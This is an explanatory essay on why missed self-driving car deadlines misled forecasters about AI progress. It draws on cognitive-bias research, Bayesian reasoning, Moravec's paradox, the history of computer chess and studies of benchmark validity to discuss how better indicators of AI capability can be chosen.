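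Karpathy's explanation is that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. Getting to 99% takes as much work again, and so does getting from there to 99.9%. The demonstration therefore comes early and reveals little about how many nines the product will need. Karpathy said this applies wherever failure has severe consequences, including in serious software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people. It doesn't apply to a programmer's weekend project.

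Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving cars had gone into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models could supply, because they were still "pretty fallible". Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs very little, whereas another robotaxi requires a whole car. Karpathy readily agreed. "Bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," he said, and he expected industries built on bits to adapt much faster.

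The march of nines fits METR's figures quite well. If every nine takes equal work, steady effort produces exponential growth in the time between failures. Each nine makes failures ten times rarer, which takes about 3.3 doublings of that time. Those doublings would take five and a half years at Tesla's measured rate, but 13 months at four months per doubling. Software could therefore need as many nines as driving and still reach them five times as fast.

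Karpathy remembered faster progress at Tesla. He thought his team had gained "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, which would mean a doubling every six to nine months. He admitted he didn't know the number, and he may have been counting something other than disengagements. If his recollection is more accurate than the tracker data, driving improved almost as fast as software did over the long run, and it took so long mainly because it had further to go.

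### The record since

Both men's predictions have held up fairly well, though Christiano's view fits the speed of progress in software better. Some of the evidence comes from Karpathy himself. In a later interview with the investment firm Sequoia, he dated a turning point in AI coding tools to December 2025, only two months after he spoke to Patel. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, the tools had been "kind of helpful" until then, and now he had "never felt more behind as a programmer". Programmers started using these tools before they reached 99.999% reliability. In November 2026, METR estimated in a heavily redacted study that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reported.

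Karpathy had expected AI to take on most of the routine work in jobs such as call centres, while people supervised and handled the rest. His view fits what happens when people hand over whole pieces of work. OpenAI's agents still succeeded at only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, even though the company had strong reasons to make them succeed. Agents with that success rate need a good deal of supervision.

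His judgment of the cars themselves has only partly held up. He called robotaxi deployments "pretty minimal" and doubted that they paid for themselves. A year later Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, which is hard to call minimal. But the freeway ban is the kind of limit he meant when he said driving was unfinished.

They disagree most about software in which a single failure does great harm, and METR's time horizons provide little evidence about such software. METR publishes them for success rates of 50% and 80%. A figure for 99% would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to a few faulty ones. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar but has not measured it.

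## Why is a conspicuous task easily mistaken for a typical one?

Driving was a salient task for AI, meaning one that draws attention because it is familiar, visible or dramatic. People could have learned much about the rest of AI from it only if it was also representative, meaning that it improved at about the same rate as the other tasks they wanted to know about. Confusing the two is the kind of mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied in the 1970s, when they investigated how people estimate probabilities without calculating them. No study seems to have tested their ideas on the AI forecasts of 2018, so applying them to self-driving cars is an interpretation.

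### The examples people remember

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it goes wrong when something is memorable for another reason.

In one experiment, people heard a recording of 39 names. Some lists contained 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and in others the men were the more famous ones. Of the 99 people who had to say whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the more famous names, which was always the smaller group. Other listeners, who tried to write down the names from memory, recalled about 12 of the famous names on average but only about 8 of the others.

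Someone judging AI's progress in 2018 might have relied on the examples they could remember in much the same way. The Uber crash and the missed launch dates would have come to mind more easily than a translation program that had become slightly better since the previous year. More Americans recognised virtual assistants as AI than recognised self-driving cars as AI, but the cars were probably the easiest example of AI in trouble to remember.

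Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge how likely an unprecedented event is by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to it, and that one compelling story makes it harder to think of others. An AI winter caused by self-driving cars was easy to imagine because the AI researcher Drew McDermott had already described one. In a passage Mitchell quotes from the 1984 debate on AI winters, he asked his audience to suppose that funding collapsed within five years "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". A winter did begin about five years later, though Mitchell attributes it to a wider set of disappointments, including rule-based programs that could not cope with new situations.

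The closest research on self-driving cars is about fear of crashes. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021) lists availability among the reasons people may overestimate the danger. When a Tesla driver died in 2016 with Autopilot switched on, every major American news organisation covered it. None of the more than 40,000 other road deaths that year got nearly as much attention. People misjudge other causes of death in a similar way. In a 1978 study described in Read the Sequences' *Availability*, people thought murder was more common than suicide, though suicide killed twice as many. Judging a whole field by its most reported product looks like the same mistake, but these studies did not measure it.

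### What a stall looks like

People also judge probability by resemblance, a habit that Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, called representativeness. They told one group of people that a set of personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Without a sketch, people correctly put the chance that someone was an engineer at 70% or 30%, depending on their group. Then they read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and no children, whose colleagues liked him. The sketch contained no clue to his profession, but it led both groups to ignore the proportions and put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%.

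A stall in deep learning would almost certainly have made robotaxis late, but we can't conclude from their lateness that a stall was likely. The signs did fit a stall. Companies had promised too much, and by 2019 they were retreating and some investors were losing confidence. But to judge how likely a stall was, we would also need to know how often a product is late while the technology behind it is doing well. Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper describes a clinician who makes a similar mistake. He notices that nearly all the suicidal patients he can remember were severely depressed, and concludes that a depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide, although only a minority do.

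Driving also resembles what people mean by general intelligence. A driver has to see, predict what others will do and act in time, so driving looks like a small sample of everything AI would need to do. At best it is a sample of one, and people put too much faith in small samples. Tversky and Kahneman asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, had more days when over 60% of the babies were boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples stray further from the average, but only 21 of the 95 students chose it and 53 expected no real difference. Experienced research psychologists also trust small samples too much, so expertise in AI may not have protected people much from this mistake.

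### How much should a missed deadline change one's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the clinician left out. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose someone in 2018 sees a 30% chance that deep learning will stall broadly, and a 98% chance that companies will miss their robotaxi deadlines if it does. Let $q$ be the chance that they will miss them even if deep learning doesn't stall. Once the deadlines have passed without robotaxis, the probability of a stall should be

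$$P(\text{stall} \mid \text{missed}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.98}{0.30 \times 0.98 + 0.70 \times q}$$

| Chance of missing the deadlines without a stall ($q$) | Probability of a stall if companies miss them | Probability of a stall if companies meet them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 1% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 70% | 38% | 3% |
| 85% | 33% | 5% |
| 95% | 31% | 15% |

Someone who thinks the deadlines were probably unrealistic anyway, and sets $q$ at 85%, should move only from 30% to 33%. Someone who sets $q$ at 30% should move from 30% to 58%. These two people can agree about everything else, including how badly a stall would hurt the cars, and still disagree about whether late robotaxis are important news about AI. Raising the 98% to 100% would hardly change either result.

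The last column shows that robotaxis arriving on time would have been stronger evidence than robotaxis arriving late. With $q$ at 85%, an on-time arrival would have cut the probability of a stall from 30% to 5%. But most observers should have expected the cars to be late.

There were good reasons in 2018 to choose a high $q$. Executives benefited from naming early dates, and the few specialists Christiano consulted were much less hopeful. Large projects also tend to run late because many things have to go right. Suppose a robotaxi service needs seven things, such as working software, a supply of cars and a permit, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all seven are ready is $0.9^7$, or 48%. If each has an 80% chance, it falls to 21%, so $q$ is 79% even without a stall in deep learning.

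People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although these were slightly less likely to succeed. Tversky and Kahneman thought the same error makes planners too confident that a project will finish on time.

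Anyone who chose 30% had to trust the executives' dates and believe that little besides a failure of deep learning could delay the cars. Even then, a missed deadline might have shown only that the executives were poor forecasters.

People can also easily count the same evidence several times. Six big companies missed their dates. With $q$ at 85%, treating the six misses as independent evidence would raise the probability of a stall to 50%. But the companies were working on the same problem and had set their dates in competition, so one miss made the others more likely. Tversky and Kahneman found that people grow more confident when pieces of evidence agree, even if they agree only because they overlap.

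### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell attributes the failed forecasts for 2020 to mistaken ideas about intelligence. Her 2021 paper describes four fallacies that make people, including experts, too optimistic about AI.

One mistake is to see every success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell uses the fallacy to explain why people expect too much of AI, but it can also make them too pessimistic. If they assume that AI advances along a single path, slow progress on self-driving cars seems to delay every later advance.

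Another fallacy is to assume that a program has the ability its name describes. In 1976 McDermott complained that programmers would call a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood something. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince themselves that it did. Mitchell finds the same problem in tests of "reading comprehension" that programs can pass by exploiting statistical patterns. Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" fit her description well, because the names led buyers to expect more than a neutral label would have.

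Mitchell also objects to the idea that intelligence is all in the brain and so could exist in a computer with no body. She cites research that links human thought to movement, perception and emotion. If machines need the same links, driving should be a better test of general intelligence than Go. But her evidence is about people, and AI has since improved greatly at language and mathematics without a body. For forecasting, this is therefore the least useful of her four points.

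The remaining fallacy is that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". People assume that anything they do without thinking will be easy for a machine. Mitchell's examples of what is hardest for machines include making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded pavement and carrying on a conversation. The conversation example looked dated within about a year and a half, when ChatGPT came out. She was right that people misjudge difficulty, but that didn't enable her to predict which hard task would become easier next.

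### Moravec's paradox

This mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement.

Moravec (1991) gave examples from the laboratory in *The Universal Robot*. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems. The best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot able to find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

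Hans Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and he thought we do it badly. We fail to notice how impressive our perception is because everyone has it, and we admire chess because few people play it well.

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) compared human abilities to a slowly flooding landscape. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, already under water. The water had just reached the foothills, where chess and theorem proving were. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks.

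Anyone who accepted this picture had reason to doubt the robotaxi deadlines because, as Christiano later argued, driving depends on abilities near the peaks. Frey and Osborne's model rated taxi driving as easy to automate, which is the mistake Moravec described. In 1991 he had also noticed that new methods in robotics tended to produce "simple showcase demonstrations" and then get stuck on real problems, which is a fair description of self-driving cars 25 years later.

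The same picture gave people a reason not to draw conclusions about intellectual work when the cars were late. If driving is near the top of the landscape, the water can cover all the foothills before robotaxis are allowed on the freeway. Someone who concludes that a computer that can't drive must be decades away from writing good software or proving a new theorem is assuming that driving is near the bottom. METR's estimates, in which AI improved several times as fast at software and mathematics as Tesla's cars did at driving, are much closer to the picture with driving near the top.

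The paradox is less reliable as a timetable. Moravec himself expected the first general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, and thought some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan went further, arguing in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox and that it has no predictive power. To test it, researchers would have to take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. These are some of his examples:

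| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Noughts and crosses, measuring the brightness of an image | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting share prices |

Narayanan says AI researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Programs that play noughts and crosses attract little interest, and few serious researchers work on predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so Moravec's paradox seems true because of how researchers chose the examples. He also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of a hard problem. It improved abruptly around 2012 through deep learning, whose main ideas existed before Moravec published his book.

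His objection weakens the paradox as a general law, but it helps explain the mistake about driving. Journalists and researchers are most interested in tasks that people find easy and machines have not yet mastered, so the tasks they watch make AI look more stuck than it is. Driving stayed in the top right of the table for decades, so it was a good subject for articles even though it was not representative of AI as a whole.

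Narayanan also thinks AI reasoning is still largely unsolved in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, partly because no one can give a program quick, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. METR's finding that models do much better on work a computer can check is consistent with this. Whether such feedback is available probably predicts how hard a task is for AI better than whether a person finds it hard. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, says forecasters should consider, among other things, the cost of this feedback and the supply of training data.

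### Chess, the fruit fly of AI

Chess was the most famous indicator of AI progress before self-driving cars, and it misled people in the opposite direction. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time at a Soviet physics institute to play chess by post. He called chess the "drosophila" of artificial intelligence, according to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011). Geneticists had bred drosophila, or fruit flies, by the million because what they learned from them applied to other animals.

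Chess had advantages for research. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first published article on programming a computer to play it, pointed out in 1950 that its rules and goal were exact, and that it was neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. He also thought that a computer that played well would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1973 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon and his colleague William Chase called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect.

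John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", liked the comparison of chess to fruit flies but disliked how programmers applied it. McCarthy (1989) complained that computer chess had become more like a sport and a business than a science. In *AI as Sport*, a review published a few weeks after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, McCarthy (1997) compared chess programmers to geneticists who had spent their time since 1910 racing fruit flies, and wrote that "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

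McCarthy had specific losses in mind. Human players consider only a few promising moves, and early programs tried to do the same, but they sometimes threw out good ones. Around 1969 programmers found that it worked better to let the computer examine every move. An early Soviet program could also recognise that a move resembled one that had already failed in a similar position. Later programs dropped this ability and rejected the same bad moves millions of times. Human players also divide the board into regions, study them separately and then consider how they interact. He imagined a board 8 squares high and 32 wide, on which people would play almost as well as before but existing programs could not look far ahead.

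Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Its victory over Kasparov correctly suggested that people would not stay ahead of computers at chess for long. In 2018 he wrote that a chess app on a phone might be stronger than Deep Blue. The victory was also good evidence that fast search could solve other problems with exact rules and few enough choices at each step.

But Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was a poor guide even to the board game Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves in a typical position, while a Go player can have up to 361, far too many for Deep Blue's approach. McCarthy thought Go programs would have to divide the board into regions as people do, and admitted that nobody knew how to make a computer do that well. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years after Deep Blue's win, using neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering. The chess victory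 was an even worse guide to driving, since seven years after it no car could finish DARPA's first desert race.

Experts also misjudged the timing. After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, but they needed only one. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake and noted that many people were now hurrying to say the result had no bearing on the future of AI.

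Moravec drew on the match when he forecast that affordable machines would equal the whole brain in the 2020s. He estimated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a computer with about a thirtieth of the brain's power, which seemed consistent with his other estimates. The date looks respectable now, given how much AI has improved in that decade, but he based it mainly on the falling cost of computing and could have reached it without the chess.

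He also noticed that chess benefited from its fame. A program called Chinook had been beating the best human draughts players since 1994, but draughts was not glamorous and few people cared. Chess could earn a computer company millions of dollars' worth of free publicity, so companies lent chess programmers their best machines. The computers that most other AI researchers used stayed at roughly the same power from 1960 to 1990. Chess programs therefore improved partly because they attracted attention, and researchers working on less famous problems could not expect the same progress.

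## How can a better indicator of AI progress be chosen?

Self-driving cars became an indicator of AI progress because people were already watching them. A forecaster can also choose indicators by starting with the development they care about and working back to the abilities that would have to come first. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) turned this idea into a procedure in *Artificial Canaries*. They call the abilities worth watching "canaries", after the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

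### The canaries method

The procedure goes as follows:

1. Name the event of interest. It might be a research breakthrough, the automation of half of all jobs, or a particular harm such as the manipulation of voters.
2. Ask a varied group of experts for milestones on the way to it. Each expert should answer from their own work, so machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack.
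3. Have the experts map the milestones, drawing an arrow from A to B if progress on A would make progress on B more likely.
4. Watch the milestones that underpin many others, and any bottleneck on the way to an important one.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Their earlier workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, lists 34 milestones from interviews with 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as philosophy and animal cognition. One of the opening questions was what deep learning would never be able to do, and the answers ranged from grammar and common sense to conscious perception.

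After drawing the arrows, they picked out three candidate canaries:

| Candidate | What it means | What it might help unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-like representations | Breaking an input into its parts and attaching symbols to them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts |
| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge so that the system can find and revise it later | Continual learning, reinterpreting old data |
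| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions | Reasoning about causes |

The researchers call their map far from definitive because they drew it themselves instead of having the experts do it. The workshop paper had only two canaries and left out unobservables, so the result depends a good deal on how many arrows a milestone needs to count as a canary.

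They also acknowledge that experts may never agree on one map, particularly for an event as vague as high-level machine intelligence, and that a poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several. A wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research, and a good one could help developers reach the event sooner. A canary is also of little use if the later milestones follow it almost immediately.

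AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. If the map was right, AI must have made progress on symbol-like representations first. But nobody can say when that happened, because Cremer and Whittlestone suggested building tests for the canaries but didn't provide any.

Asking experts what a method lacks may also lead them to underestimate how much it can improve with more data and computing power. Experts named deep learning's disproportionate need for both as one limit, and companies mostly dealt with it by supplying more. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), the computing power used to train language models grew tenfold every five years until 2017, when researchers introduced the type of network behind today's language models, and tenfold every 1.2 years after that.

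### Where driving would sit on the map

Cremer and Whittlestone took the word "canary" from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. His warning signs of approaching human-level AI included self-driving cars, but only once they drove as well as people. The others were programs that frame their own learning problems, AI doctors, and a voice assistant that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"* reprints his 2020 article with comments by a critic, who objected that AI capable of such things would already be close to human level, leaving too little time to prepare.

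The signs also turned out to be largely independent of each other. ChatGPT could hold a substantive conversation less than three years later, when driverless taxis were still rare, so someone watching only the cars would have had no warning.

Etzioni did not map what each ability would make possible. For driving, a few of the 34 milestones give a rough answer, though another person might fill in this table differently:

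| Milestone | Does a robotaxi need it? | Who else would benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence: knowing that a hidden object still exists | Yes | Makers of delivery vehicles and mobile robots |
| Estimating uncertainty | Yes | Many fields, including medicine |
| Learning where data are rare or expensive, as with crashes | Yes | Many fields |
| Applying lessons from one domain to another | Not much, within a mapped area | Almost every field |
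| Reading comprehension | Hardly | Office workers, lawyers, translators |
| Finding mathematical proofs | No | Mathematicians, some programmers |

A working robotaxi in 2020 would have helped the development of self-driving trucks, delivery vehicles and other machines that move among people, and might have brought better ways of handling uncertainty and rare events. But it would have done little for translation, programming or mathematics. On a map like Cremer and Whittlestone's, driving depends on many other advances, while few depend on it. Waymo's large early improvement in detecting pedestrians fits this pattern, because the company credited it to work with Google's AI researchers.

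Robotaxis have many prerequisites, so their late arrival was weaker evidence about AI progress than an on-time arrival would have been. Companies can also make up for a missing ability with detailed maps or remote helpers, so even a working robotaxi shows less AI progress than it seems to.

By 2019, predicting the next word in a text was a much better indicator of AI progress than self-driving cars, because getting better at it seemed to improve a model's performance across a whole field of language tasks. Kearns recounts that in 2018 researchers had proposed recasting summarisation, sentiment analysis and many other language tasks as questions for a single model to answer. A year later, OpenAI's researchers found that larger models trained on internet text seemed to improve at all of these tasks.

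A better indicator is easier to pick out in hindsight, but some people noticed one at the time. A reader commenting on the response to Etzioni pointed to Winograd schemas, sentences in which a program must work out what a word like "it" refers to. GPT-2 had raised the best language-model score on them from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%. Etzioni had used a question of this kind to show how little Amazon's Alexa understood.

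### Does the test measure what people think it measures?

A well-chosen ability still needs a test, and the test can easily measure something other than that ability. Psychologists call how well a test measures what its users say it measures its construct validity. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or pictures that researchers use to compare AI systems.

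Raji and colleagues argue that no fixed collection could represent vision or language as a whole, and that benchmarks should test specific tasks in a stated context. Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of pictures, and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress towards general vision or language understanding, and in 2021 Microsoft still called a better-than-human score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI". But GLUE's creators chose its eight or nine tasks from 30 that colleagues had proposed, largely on practical grounds such as licensing. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only 1% from China.

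By this standard, a robotaxi service is an excellent test of a company's ability to run one, but its validity as a measure of AI progress is doubtful.

ImageNet complicates the argument because it was a poor measure of vision in general but a very good early indicator of wider AI progress. Raji and colleagues accept that the deep-learning boom would not have been possible without it. It was a good indicator because other fields could use the methods that succeeded on it in 2012, which also brought unexpectedly fast progress in speech recognition and translation. By 2018 ImageNet scores had little room left to rise, so they were no longer a useful indicator, and Piekniewski mistook their levelling off for a stall in AI progress.

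Researchers still seldom check the validity of benchmarks thoroughly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles introducing language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Even good exams written for people can give misleading results when models take them. The AIME, for instance, uses numbers that suit contestants without calculators, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

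In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks' labels describe what they measure. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, a model's rank on one reasoning test should be closer to its rank on other reasoning tests than to its rank on knowledge tests, but often it was not. The rankings from one well-known test of social bias were even closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

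This sounds like good news for anyone who wants to follow AI with a single test, since many capability benchmarks would put the models in a similar order. But two measures can agree perfectly on the order and still move at very different speeds. Suppose the time horizons for cars and for software both start at one hour, and double every 20 months and every 4 months. After $t$ months,

$$\log_2 h_{\text{cars}} = \frac{t}{20} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2 h_{\text{software}} = \frac{t}{4}$$

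The logarithm of software's improvement is always five times the logarithm of the cars' improvement, so the two logarithms are perfectly correlated. Yet after five years the cars have improved 8-fold and software about 33,000-fold. Judging whether a task is representative therefore requires comparing rates of improvement over the same years, not just correlations.

### Five things to look for

These considerations, together with the trouble people had interpreting self-driving cars, suggest five practical criteria:

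| A good indicator has | How driving did in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Methods and inputs in common with the fields one wants to know about | Partly. Perception used deep learning, but much of the planning was hand-written, and lidar data are no use to a translator |
| Results that don't depend on regulation or roll-out | Badly. A launch also needed permits, vehicles, staff and a company willing to take the risk |
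| Graded scores | Partly. A launch was pass or fail, and companies counted disengagements differently |
| A rule, fixed in advance, for what counts | Badly. Most promises did not name a level of automation |
| Company: other fields that people follow alongside it | Badly. Commentators drew conclusions about AI mainly from the cars |

A good indicator should separate capability from roll-out, because regulation can delay technology that works. Even with flawless software, GM could still have been waiting in 2019 for NHTSA's answer about steering wheels. A pass-or-fail measure also hides progress. Waymo's miles per disengagement more than doubled between 2016 and 2019, but the answer to "Can anyone in Phoenix hail a car with no driver?" was no throughout.

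The argument over Musk's million robotaxis shows how a fixed rule for what counts can make a prediction easier to judge. In the report that Brooks quoted, Musk predicted a million cars with self-driving "hardware", which could have come true without a single taxi ride. Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat the million robotaxis if they were "functioning on the road", which was a better test but left open whether a taxi with an employee at the wheel counted. Brooks's three conditions settled that question and made his later change of mind about remote helpers easy to spot.

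Following several fields helps because their errors partly cancel out. Kearns makes this argument for using many mathematics benchmarks instead of one. How much it helps depends on whether the tests have the same faults. If each of $n$ measures has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right)$$

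Averaging ten measures with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to a tenth of a single measure's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten measures reduces the variance only to 55%, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. Benchmarks that a computer can mark probably share many errors, because they all leave out work that a computer can't mark. Adding one measure from a quite different field, even driving, could therefore improve the indicator more than adding ten similar benchmarks.

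### METR's software tasks

METR's time horizon is a much better indicator than driving was. It measures models that people also use for other desk work, no regulator has to approve the test, and the scores can show gradual progress. METR also states what counts as success, though it has changed the tasks. The main weakness is that the tasks are concentrated in software, where a computer can check much of the work.

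METR acknowledges that benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also thinks researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would make AI progress look faster than it is.

A time horizon also cannot measure every field. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and still answered 67.4% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so a video's length has little to do with how hard it is. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

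Whether the focus on software is a fault depends on which event one wants to predict. Software is a reasonable indicator of when AI will change office work. But METR notes that when AI will be able to do everything probably depends on the last skills to be automated. If so, the slowest fields are the best indicators of that date, and Brooks had a good reason to pay attention to driving.

### Famous problems in mathematics

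AI companies have increasingly used unsolved mathematical problems to show what their models can do. Of all the indicators, a famous problem has the clearest rule for success, because mathematicians stated the problem long before the model existed and a proof is either correct or not. But each problem gives only a pass-or-fail result and covers only one field.

On 11 September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, objected to this practice in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The medallists did not dispute that AI can solve such problems, but they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as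 quoted in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026). Famous problems had served as markers of progress because whoever solved one had usually found a new method in doing so.

This objection concerns construct validity. Solving a problem was a good sign of new understanding when people did it, but it may not be when machines do. Muehlhauser (2016) recounts that some early AI researchers assumed a similar connection in the case of chess.

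Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. He may well be right, but then mathematicians will understand the proofs later, and a proof alone doesn't show how much they will understand.

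The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. A solved problem is excellent evidence that AI can find proofs, and the medallists' objection doesn't weaken that evidence. But a solved problem is much weaker evidence about the health of mathematics, or about how AI will do in fields where nobody can check answers so precisely.

*Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) describes mathematicians' concern that industry publicity, repeated uncritically in the media, gives a distorted picture of what their subject is for. The Leiden Declaration, which Harris co-wrote, warns of a "strong commercial incentive" for technology companies to overstate what their products can do, The Next Web reported. Carmakers had similar incentives when they announced launch dates for self-driving cars. A proof is much harder to exaggerate than a launch date, but a company can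 still choose which problems to attempt and which successes to announce.

### Benchmark indices

An index combines many benchmarks into one number and is the only one of these indicators designed to cover several fields. It also shows partial progress, at least until models answer nearly every question correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which leaves little room for improvement on those tests.

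A single index works best if one general ability lies behind all the scores. Zhu (2026) examined this in *One Capability or Many?*, using twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard. One factor accounted for most of what the benchmarks had in common, and release date alone explained about half of the variation in that factor. Zhu then hid the scores on four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, one benchmark at a time, and tried to predict them from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores modestly better than one, but the result reversed with a different family of statistical methods.

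Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a single index can probably show that the models of 2026 are far ahead of those of 2023. It is less reliable for comparing two current models, because the differences it averages away matter more in that comparison. An index is therefore more useful for following AI's overall progress than for deciding which model to buy.

### Is a flawed measure better than an impression?

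Every indicator has many faults, but using one may still be better than relying on a general sense of how AI is doing. Cremer and Whittlestone considered the related objection that a wrong map could be worse than no map. They replied that policymakers without a map would fall back on individual scholars' ad hoc estimates, which would probably be wrong more often. They had no figures to support this, and said the only way to settle it was to use the method and track its predictions.

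In the 1980s DARPA began funding speech and translation research in which everyone trained their programs on the same public data and a referee scored them on the same test. Raji and colleagues criticize later benchmarks, but they describe this approach as a remedy for a field that had been impressed by attractive theories instead of results. Researchers could test an idea every hour instead of twice a year, and could see small improvements. The tests were narrow, but they matched the practical tasks the researchers wanted to improve.

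California's disengagement reports were a much worse measure, but unlike impressions, they could be used to test a forecast. The next set of figures showed that the plateau of 2017 had not continued. Piekniewski's prediction of an AI winter couldn't be tested this way because it had no date and no agreed measure.

People could use the published figures to correct mistakes only about Waymo's cars. Even someone who followed the figures carefully would have had no reason to expect ChatGPT.
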